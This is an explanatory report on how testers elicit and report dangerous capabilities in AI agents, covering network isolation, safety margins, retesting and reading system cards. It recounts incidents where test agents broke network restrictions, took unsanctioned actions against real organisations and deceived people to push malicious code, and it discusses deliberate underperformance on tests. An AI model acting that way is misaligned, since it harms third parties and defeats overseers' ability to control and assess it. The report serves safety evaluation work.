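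AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, mainly so that agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people in the attempt, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

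Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI reported, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The three cases had different technical causes. OpenAI's agents broke through a restriction, Anthropic's used a connection that should not have existed, and AISI's used one that the testers had provided. But all three involved tasks that were extremely hard or faulty. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some of Anthropic's models turned to real systems after failing to reach the simulated target. In several of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task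 had no permitted solution.

Checking that a task can be solved therefore protects other people as well as the accuracy of the score. This check is not enough, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. An agent should also have a way to report that a task seems broken and stop without inventing an answer. OpenAI now trains models to do this.

### Recorded pages, filtered access or full isolation

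Testers can restrict the internet in several ways, and each allows them to measure something different.

| Set-up | What a tester can measure | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded web copy | How well the agent finds, reads and applies published material | Live services, and pages that nobody saved |
| Filtered access | How well the agent uses particular live databases, software sources or services | Help from sites outside the filter |
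| Full isolation | What the agent can do with its own knowledge and the tools and documents supplied | Anything else an attacker would find online |

A recorded web copy is a collection of saved pages that the agent can search while cut off from the internet. It suits literature questions and most tests of whether retrieval helps. The tester can remove known solutions and give every model the same pages, so results remain comparable a year later. The collection also needs many irrelevant pages, because if it holds only the documents that matter, the tester has already done most of the search. A recorded copy can't test work that depends on a live service, such as running a calculation on a public database's website.

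Filtered access makes such work possible, but live pages change between runs, and a permitted site may contain solutions. A site where agents can download software may also let them publish files or contact people. Filters that allow reading but block posting reduce this risk, though they can fail, as OpenAI's restriction on software installation did. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It will require testers to justify internet access in each case instead of allowing it by default.

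Full isolation is the safest choice for testing whether an agent can break into a system. Testers can install the usual security programs beforehand and include their manuals, which removes most legitimate reasons for the agent to go online. The score may still understate what an attacker with a browser could do. Testers can measure this shortfall by running the same tasks with a recorded copy of the web. If the two scores are close, open internet access would probably have added risk but little information.

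An isolated environment is only as good as its weakest connection. A server that supplies recorded pages or software is one more program for the agent to attack, and Anthropic's agents had internet access although the company believed they did not. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, draws a checklist from the OpenAI and Anthropic reports:

1. State the test's objective and which systems are in scope.
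2. List every tool, password and network route available to the agent.
3. Test those routes before the run.
4. Keep network logs as well as transcripts.
5. Decide who can pause the test, who handles an alarm and who notifies the people affected.

The agent's prompt should also state the scope. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly listed the permitted systems. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training.

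A person or program also has to monitor the test while it runs. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

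## Allowing for improvements the tester did not try

Even after testers remove false successes and fix technical faults, the score covers only the scaffolds, tools and budgets they tried. Someone else may find a better scaffold later, or may already have one the testers haven't seen. Epoch AI therefore advises testers to use the best additions available and to treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

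Many people who could not afford to train a leading model can afford to improve one. Epoch AI found that adapting a model to use one of the methods it surveyed cost less than 10% as much as the original training, and often less than 0.1%. Nobody knows how much such improvements could raise a model's capabilities in total. Epoch AI suspects that each one adds less when developers combine several, but it found few studies that measured them both separately and together.

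A safety margin is an allowance for these later improvements. In METR's example protocol, the tester adds a plausible amount of improvement to the measured score and compares the result with the capability threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on what the company is deciding. A company that wants to publish a model's weights has to allow for whatever finetuning other people might do, while one about to train a larger version has to allow for that version's abilities.

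The European Union's Code of Practice, which AI companies can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, commits companies that sign it to such a margin. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, elicitation that fell short and safeguards that people get around. Companies must also describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office. The chapter does not specify how large the margin should be.

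### METR's attempt to measure the gap in 2024

METR ran an experiment in 2024 to estimate roughly how large a margin testers need. It tested versions of GPT-4, now an old model, on 195 moderately easy tasks from 12 families. Some tasks involved programming, repairing servers or small security exercises, but three sets of questions carried 55% of the weight. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

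The main results, with 95% intervals, were:

1. The raw GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks (plus or minus 2 points) in a basic scaffold with a command line and Python.
2. The June 2023 version, after OpenAI's further training, solved 30% (plus or minus 6) in the same scaffold.
3. That version solved 38% (plus or minus 6) in METR's most advanced scaffold.

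METR's scaffold used OpenAI's tool-calling format and added file editing, browsing, vision and aids for structured reasoning. At each step, the model proposed eight actions and a second model chose one. METR had finetuned the second model from GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The last gain therefore involved some training, although the model that proposed the actions stayed the same.

METR calculated that OpenAI's training added 26 points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the advanced scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Treating the two samples as independent gives a 95% interval for that gain from just below zero to about 16 points. The true interval may be narrower because the agents attempted the same tasks, but the data are still compatible with no gain.

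METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, even though METR had given ReAct its own command tools because the results were very poor without them. A tester who had used either one without comparing it with a simple loop would have needed a larger margin to make up for the weaker scaffold.

The experiment has biases in both directions. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the effect of OpenAI's training. It also kept some families of tasks only if an agent running GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in the family, which may have inflated the differences between agents. On the other hand, METR could finetune only through OpenAI's service, and it left out obvious methods such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks also did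 not test dangerous skills. OpenAI had probably done less to improve GPT-4 at those skills, so there may have been more room for easy gains on them.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to increase an agent's ability dramatically once its developer has competently trained the model to act as an agent. Developers now routinely do this training, so a current model's starting score should already include the larger gain in the experiment. That gain would still matter if somebody stole a model before its developer had finished training it. A tester who had measured only the raw GPT-4 would have needed a margin of about 25 points to cover what OpenAI's later training added.

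Some later results are less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to act, still gained 36 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a better scaffold. Newer models also keep improving at token budgets a hundred times METR's. A small margin for untried improvements is reasonable only if the tested scaffold already had the basic equipment and a large budget.

### What an attacker could gain for $36

METR measured what a skilled team could add to a model's performance. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei and colleagues instead considered an attacker with a fixed budget of eight hours' use of one H100 graphics chip, which costs less than $36. The attacker can run the model, change its weights and scaffold, and check automatically whether an attack has worked. The attacker gets no help from experts, outside information or a stronger model, because such help would make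 it unclear how much of the danger came from the model under test.

The researchers examined five kinds of improvement. The attacker can make more attempts, allow more rounds of action in each attempt, or have the model rewrite its instructions after a failure. Before the attack, the attacker can also have the model redesign its own scaffold, or can train the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks, which is the only one of the five that changes the model's weights.

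The table below shows success rates on the 36 test tasks from a secondary-school competition, calculated from the study's counts of failed tasks. Every row fits within the budget. The starting rates differ slightly because they come from different sets of runs.

| Improvement | Changes the weights | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent attempts instead of one | No | 58% | 81% |
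| Ten attempts, with instructions rewritten after each failure | No | 55% | 81% |
| 30 rounds per attempt instead of 20 | No | 55% | 58% |
| Two redesigns of the scaffold | No | 55% | 63% |
| Five passes of training on successful attempts | Yes | 55% | 53% |

Most of the available gain came from repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues rank rewriting the instructions as the most effective method within the budget, but after ten tries it left an average of 6.7 tasks unsolved, only slightly fewer than the 7.0 left by independent attempts. A tester who already reports pass@10 has counted most of this gain and should not add it again as a margin.

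The evidence that training helped is weak. Wei and colleagues report that the model did consistently better on the test tasks after five passes over its 33 successful attempts, but by their failure counts it did slightly worse. Training and its evaluation used 7.1 of the eight hours, which left little time for extra attempts. The training run was very small, so it does not show what a better-funded attacker could achieve by finetuning.

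Two redesigns of the scaffold raised the average number of solved tasks by 3.0. Over the same redesigns, failures in which the scaffold could not read the model's output fell from 2.9 tasks to none. Much of the gain may therefore have come from repairing a spurious failure that a careful tester would have fixed before measuring anything.

The margin also depends on whether the attacker can start again. In a stateful setting, where a failed attempt leaves traces, Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt. That leaves only the last three improvements in the table, the largest of which adds 8 points. A tester could therefore justify a smaller margin for attacks on a closely monitored network than for work on a copied program that the attacker can reset.

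The fixed-budget comparison covers only these fairly easy tasks and one modest model. On Cybench, raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 increased the average number of tasks solved in a single attempt only from 2.0 to 2.5 of 40. Real attackers can also add a browser, correct the agent by hand or spend more than $36. The study's method is more useful to testers than its percentages because it lets them measure future improvement for a stated attacker and budget instead of guessing.

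### A fixed margin and the measurement error

The simplest way to allow for improvements the tester did not try is to require safeguards at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. Epoch AI calls the gap between the two levels a safety buffer. A developer can create one by lowering the score that triggers safeguards, the number of tasks a model must pass, or the success rate that counts as passing a task. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and met a threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

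A developer can commit to a fixed margin before seeing the results, and outsiders can check whether the developer kept to it. But nobody has good evidence for any particular number. A margin of ten points would have covered METR's 8-point gain and the nearly 10 points that AISI gained from two weeks of tuning, but not the 23 points from ten attempts in Wei and colleagues' study or Astra's 36 points.

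A margin in points that suits the middle of the scale may also be larger than necessary near either end. Measured in odds, METR's 8-point gain from 30% equals a gain of only 2 points from 5%, or 5 points from 80%.

Measurement error can use up a margin before anyone improves the model. Suppose a model scores 38% plus or minus 6 points on a dangerous-capability test, the same result as METR's best agent. The threshold is 50%, and the developer adds a margin of 10 points to the score. The adjusted score is 48%, which seems to leave 2 points to spare. But if the true score is 44%, the top of the error range, the adjusted score is 54%, which is over the threshold.

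Those 2 points are smaller than the error in the score. The interval runs from 32% to 44%, and adding the margin gives 42% to 54%, which includes the threshold. If the true score were 40%, adding the margin would put it exactly at the threshold, yet the model would still score 38% or less about one time in four. The result therefore does not show that the model is safely below the threshold, even if 10 points is the right allowance for later improvement.

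If the interval includes the threshold, METR's protocol lets the tester either treat the model as having reached the threshold or run all the tasks again until the whole interval is below it, with a statistical correction for stopping when the result is favorable. In this example, the error would have to fall from 6 points to less than 2, which would take more than nine times as many tasks, or over 1,750. Repeating the original 195 would not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

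The developer should allow for the two problems separately. It is safer to start from the top of the interval, 44%, and add the 10 points for later improvement. This gives 54%, so the model counts as having reached the threshold.

A very low threshold makes much of this precision unnecessary, but models soon exceed it. METR's protocol suggested in 2024 that substantial catastrophic risk was unlikely if a model's horizon score was below one hour, even after a fourfold increase in effective training compute. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. METR had changed its method by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a developer with such a model would need a more precise argument.

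### Retesting as scaffolds improve

If a developer retests a model whenever scaffolds improve, its margin only has to cover the gains expected before the next test, rather than years of progress. For example, if new scaffolds added 2 points a month, the developer would need a 12-point margin when retesting every six months and a 2-point margin when retesting monthly.

For models whose surroundings keep changing, Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends testing under conditions slightly more favourable to an attacker than the current ones, and repeating the test as those conditions change. Monitoring can reduce the margin further. Epoch AI suggests that developers could watch how customers use a model and restrict its features or access if somebody starts to build something dangerous.

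Under the European Commission's chapter, companies similarly agree to run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute or the tools the model can use. They also agree to gather information about the model's capabilities after release, for example by following public forums and known malware.

The main objection to retesting is that it helps only while the developer controls the model. Redwood Research states that the software has to remain secure on the developer's servers for this to work. If the company publishes the weights or a thief copies them, a later test may reveal the danger, but nobody can withdraw the copies. The first test of an open-weight model therefore has to cover every improvement people will make for as long as they use it.

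Even for a model on secure servers, a developer can retest only with methods it knows about. A criminal group may keep a good scaffold private, and a public one may spread for weeks before the next test. Retesting also gives a developer repeated chances to change the test. METR warns that developers under pressure might build new evaluations that produce the result they want, and it asks for independent experts to examine any changes. Running the old test alongside the new one would make such changes easier to spot.

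### Testing with a stronger adversary

A developer can use a test team more capable than the attackers it worries about, instead of adding points to a score. Redwood Research calls such a team a bounding adversary. If the team cannot get the model to do something dangerous, a weaker attacker probably can't either, provided both have the same model and methods.

Checking this claim means comparing the two groups' labour and skills. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for terrorists acting alone. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely lone attackers, and each is probably more skilled. They can also read the same published research on scaffolds and finetuning as the terrorists, so they should keep up as methods improve.

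This makes the assumption behind the result easier to examine than a 10-point margin does. An outside reviewer can ask how many people worked on the test, what they knew and how long they had. The European Commission's chapter sets a lower standard, under which companies need only match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. It describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

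Redwood Research acknowledges that a developer probably cannot build a team that represents the whole machine-learning research community. For example, a test team of 100 people working eight hours a day for 20 days puts in 16,000 hours. If a model with public weights attracts 5,000 enthusiasts who each spend an hour a week on it, they pass that total within a month and can continue for years. They will also try a wider variety of ideas. A well-funded state agency may be smaller but have better specialists than the test team.

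A larger team may not help if the model deliberately performs below its ability, which Redwood Research treats as a separate problem. Finetuning on similar dangerous tasks may remove the behaviour. Developers can test their finetuning procedure by building a model that deliberately underperforms and checking whether the procedure recovers its known ability. This test is imperfect because a model that learned to underperform on its own may respond differently to finetuning.

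For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the best approach is to combine a strong team for the first test, a fixed date for the next one, and a margin above the measurement error large enough to last until then. A developer that plans to publish the weights cannot rely on later tests, so it needs a larger margin and a team that can finetune the model as well as build scaffolds for it.

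## Judging a test report and the conclusions it can support

Most people who rely on a dangerous-capability test, such as regulators and customers, see only the published report. They cannot rerun the test with a better scaffold, so they have to work out which conclusions the reported set-up can support.

### Why a failure shows less than a success

A model's capability on a task is the best it could do in any set-up, and a tester tries only a few:

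best score in the set-ups tested ≤ best score in all possible set-ups

A model that succeeds with bare prompting has the capability, whatever later experiments with tools show, but a failure shows only that bare prompting was not enough. In the file-hash exercise, for example, the model scored zero with bare prompting because it never saw the file.

The value of a failure as evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. In an invented example, a tester initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a skill.

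| Test | A capable model passes | An incapable model passes | Chance the model is capable after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompting | 10% | 0.1% | 99% | 47% |
| Agent with tools | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

A failure is much more informative when the model has tools. Failing without them barely changes the tester's estimate of the chance that the model has the skill, because a capable model would usually fail too. Failing with tools lowers that estimate to 10%. A pass with tools is slightly weaker evidence, because an agent has more ways to reach the answer without the skill, so checking for false successes becomes more important.

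A success shows only that the model can do the task in the test. Models greatly improved novices' written protocols in one study but had no clear effect on finished experiments in a laboratory trial. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* reports one such success, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

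### When bare prompting is enough

A bare test is useful for screening every new version of a model. A pass is reason enough to begin full testing or add safeguards, but a fail should not clear the model. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes a similar division in OpenAI's framework, between cheap "Scalable Evaluations" and less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". Developers should not use the screen to choose which of several models gets the full test, though. In the *Crucible* chemistry study, two models had almost the same score without tools but were 0.12 apart with them.

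Bare prompting is also the right choice for finding out what a model knows. For example, it can show whether filtering the training data removed hazardous knowledge, but not what the model could do after looking things up.

A bare test can also suffice for a product that will never have tools, but only if the weights are secure, since anyone who stole them could add tools. Few products qualify, because even someone using an ordinary chat product can copy a command into a terminal and paste the result back, doing by hand what a scaffold does automatically. A test with one attempt and no further conversation would understate what that person could achieve. A model that only sorts customer complaints into categories is a better example, because its users never see free text.

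### What a report has to state

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting AI tests, draws on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice. It covers choices made before the test, such as baselines, held-out tasks and precautions against contamination, as well as those made at publication. Nine items matter most for judging elicitation:

| Item | What to state | What a reader cannot judge without it |
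|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | The exact version, and whether refusals and filters were on | Whether a zero was a refusal |
| Scaffold | Its version, prompts and way of managing context | Whether the agent lost its own earlier work |
| Tools | Every program, document and database supplied | Whether a tool did the hard part |
| Network access | Open, filtered, recorded or none, with any blocked sites | Whether the agent could have copied a solution |
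| Budget | The cap, and how many failed attempts reached it | Whether a longer attempt would have helped |
| Attempts | Successes and attempts for each task | The score for a different number of attempts |
| Scoring | What counted as success, who checked it, and how cheating counted | Whether the score reflects the intended skill |
| Tuning effort | Staff time, changes tried and tasks used for tuning | How much easy improvement remains |
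| Failures inspected | How many the testers read, and the causes they found | Whether faults lowered the score |

The report should also list any human help during the run, since a person who supplies a missing password or restarts a stuck agent is part of the set-up.

Small corrections to published cards show why these details matter. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) first reported a limit of one million tokens for one result, then corrected this to no limit. Before the correction, a reader might reasonably have expected a higher limit to raise the score. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered a score with tools on HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more cases of cheating. Even from this small change, readers can see that someone checked for cheating and how much it affected the result.

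Scoring can also contain errors that don't show up in any summary figure. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on 41 questions about a collection of documents. A later audit found that most of the scoring program's errors were rejections of correct answers that used unexpected wording. Two of the questions were defective when checked against their source documents.

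A full account of a successful cyber or biology test could help an attacker. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about methods and limitations for an audit, but leave out instructions that would enable misuse. None of the nine items requires disclosing a working exploit or a laboratory procedure. If even the list of tools is too sensitive to publish, a developer can give it to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

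### What published papers leave out

Academic papers rarely state all the settings they should. *Frontier Lag*, by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, identified 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied work in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. They could analyse the full text of 4,766. Among papers where the setting applied, 71.9% described the prompting strategy, 21.2% stated whether reasoning mode was on, and 5.6% disclosed tool use. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) gave every setting that applied to their model. The rate for papers from 2026 was higher, at 3%.

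The papers also tended to test outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper used a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones grew by about four points a year.

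There is good evidence of a lag, but its size is uncertain. Most papers do not give the test date, so the audit assumes testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.8 points if the audit assumes no delay and falls to 3.8 if it assumes a full year. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.5 points.

The audit did not cover dangerous-capability tests as a group, and developers usually run those on their newest models, so its finding that papers test outdated models is weak evidence about system cards. Its finding about missing settings is more relevant, because readers need the settings to interpret a negative result, whoever publishes it. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would be reversed by using a current model with tools. Their data also did not support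 their expectation that papers with negative conclusions would use more outdated models than papers with positive ones.

Readers can easily lose track of the tested set-up even when a paper describes it properly. In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, the conclusions were about AI in general rather than the models tested. A paper might report that one small model failed at diagnosis without reasoning or search, and a newspaper might then report that AI cannot diagnose patients. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist. Its three core items are the exact model version, the capability that authors claim to have measured and whether reasoning was on, which most papers could cover in about two sentences.

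### One system card from July 2026

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI treats Sol, Terra and Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but concludes that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement.

Doubts about elicitation do not weaken the cyber finding, because a missing tool or a short budget could only have lowered the scores. Better elicitation would therefore strengthen the case for safeguards. False successes could weaken that case, but the Hugging Face intrusion also supports it, although Sol was only one of the two models involved.

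The biological finding supports a narrower conclusion. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards that a developer can make as a precaution, so it does not by itself prove that Sol helps novices in a laboratory.

The negative finding on self-improvement depends on nearly every item in the checklist. The scaffold is especially important for Sol, whose ARC-AGI-3 score nearly tripled with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol might also have scored well below its ability on a self-improvement test without these features.

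METR's judgement that Sol falls short of the Critical threshold only partly supports the negative finding, because High is a lower threshold. The tests show only that Sol did not demonstrate High-level self-improvement skill in the set-ups tested. Concluding that Sol lacks the skill requires showing that those set-ups were close to the best available.

OpenAI also concludes that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. Supporting this conclusion requires evidence from attempts to defeat the safeguards. Capability scores cannot support it, however well the testers elicited the model's abilities, because the scores measure what the model can do when it complies with requests.

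### Conclusions that rest on an earlier model

Anthropic often states its conclusions as comparisons. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. It also gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5.

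Comparing a new model with an earlier one helps because, if both ran in the same weak scaffold, some of the shortfall cancels out. But a different scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on PaperBench. A model that is weaker overall may still be stronger at the skill that matters. If Anthropic underestimated the earlier model, that error carries over to the new model's assessment.

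The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets conditions for arguing that a new model is as safe as an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must not create materially different risk scenarios, and the developer must know of no other difference, such as new tools, that would materially increase the risk. The developer must also allow for measurement error. If the reference model later proves unsuitable, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment. Showing that the new model is no more capable overall is therefore not enough to meet these conditions.

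### Binding duties and voluntary promises

The EU AI Act is binding, but the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers can show compliance by other means. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including requests for access and recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

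The Code has the most specific elicitation requirements of the documents compared here. Companies that sign it agree to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to reduce under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance. Their elicitation must match the relevant attackers' abilities and at least match the scaffolds and tools people will use with the model. A company that plans to sell a model with a browser therefore cannot rely on a test run without a browser. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that lower scores. In most cases, independent evaluators must also test the model.

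These requirements apply only to the full assessment before release. A bare test is acceptable as a screen in the lighter testing that companies do at other times.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, aims to measure all the capability that the relevant adversary could extract. According to ailabwatch, it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. The framework also has "Research Categories", for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. These include long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). If a card gives no result for one of these categories, that does not mean the risk is low.

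Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are both company policies, though laws such as California's SB 53 may make some of their promises legally binding. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify decisive tests in advance, so outsiders have to judge the evidence in each Risk Report.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued non-binding guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. CSIS describes their approach as based on marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what an actor could already do. That principle concerns the comparison group more than the scaffold, so a tester could follow it carefully and still give the model too few tools.

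Company practice can be compared more directly than company policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists which techniques eight developers reported for one model each. Only three reported any. In this table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:

| Technique | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
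|---|---|---|---|
| More computation or attempts | Cyber, CBRN, alignment | Cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, AI research, deceptive alignment |
| Scaffolding | Cyber | Used, but tests not specified | Cyber, AI research, deceptive alignment |
| Tools | Cyber, CBRN | Cyber | Cyber |
| Prompt tuning | CBRN | Used, but tests not specified | CBRN, cyber |
| Version without refusals | CBRN | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

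The institute found no mention of elicitation for Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Max. Their developers may have done it without reporting it, but readers can't treat a low score as evidence that the model is safe. The table also does not show how well developers applied each technique. A brief trial of two prompts and a month of careful tuning would both count as prompt tuning. All eight models are now old, so their developers may report more today.

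### Matching the test to an attacker

Critics often object that strong elicitation overstates the risk. A company's test team may have months of staff time, custom tools and a version of the model that never refuses. Few criminals have any of these. If the company treats whatever its team can achieve as the risk from the public product, it may restrict a useful model to stop attacks that almost nobody could carry out.

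The objection is sound if a report gives only the highest score and does not say who could reach it. Testers can avoid this by choosing the additions to suit particular attackers. One possible set of conditions is:

| Attacker | Set-up | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The developer's own agent product, public tools and a few hundred dollars | On |
| Criminal group | A general agent with published toolkits, thousands of dollars, and people who choose targets and check the output | On, with attempts to get around them |
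| State agency | A custom scaffold and toolkit, finetuned stolen weights, and a budget that reaches the plateau | Removed |

If a model scores 5% in a novice's set-up, 30% in a criminal group's and 60% in a state agency's, all three figures belong in the report. A regulator concerned about lone attackers can use the 5%, while a developer deciding how well to protect its weights needs the 60%.

The lower figures may soon rise, because toolkits spread and newer models may need less help, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the simulated Equifax network. The team behind the iPhone app experiment likewise argues that capabilities possible only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. That experiment cost about $1,000, but 97.5% of the money went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had reviewed the app. Development cost only $25, so someone with a cheaper way to check could repeat the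 project for far less. Reports should therefore date any result for a novice, and testers should repeat the test when a new toolkit or agent product appears.

The highest score can still be a misleading measure of how much a model increases risk, because the attackers best able to elicit a model's capabilities often need it least. For example, a state agency with skilled hackers might score 60% with the model and 55% without it, while a novice might go from almost nothing to 5%. CSIS recommends that US agencies develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model. These tests cost more than running a single benchmark, but they measure the increase in risk that a capability threshold usually concerns.

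The objection does not apply when the danger comes from the model itself, as in tests of self-replication or automated AI research. A model acting on its own inside a company would have whatever tools, computing power and network access the company gives it. The test should therefore include at least the best scaffold and the largest budget that the developer's own staff use.
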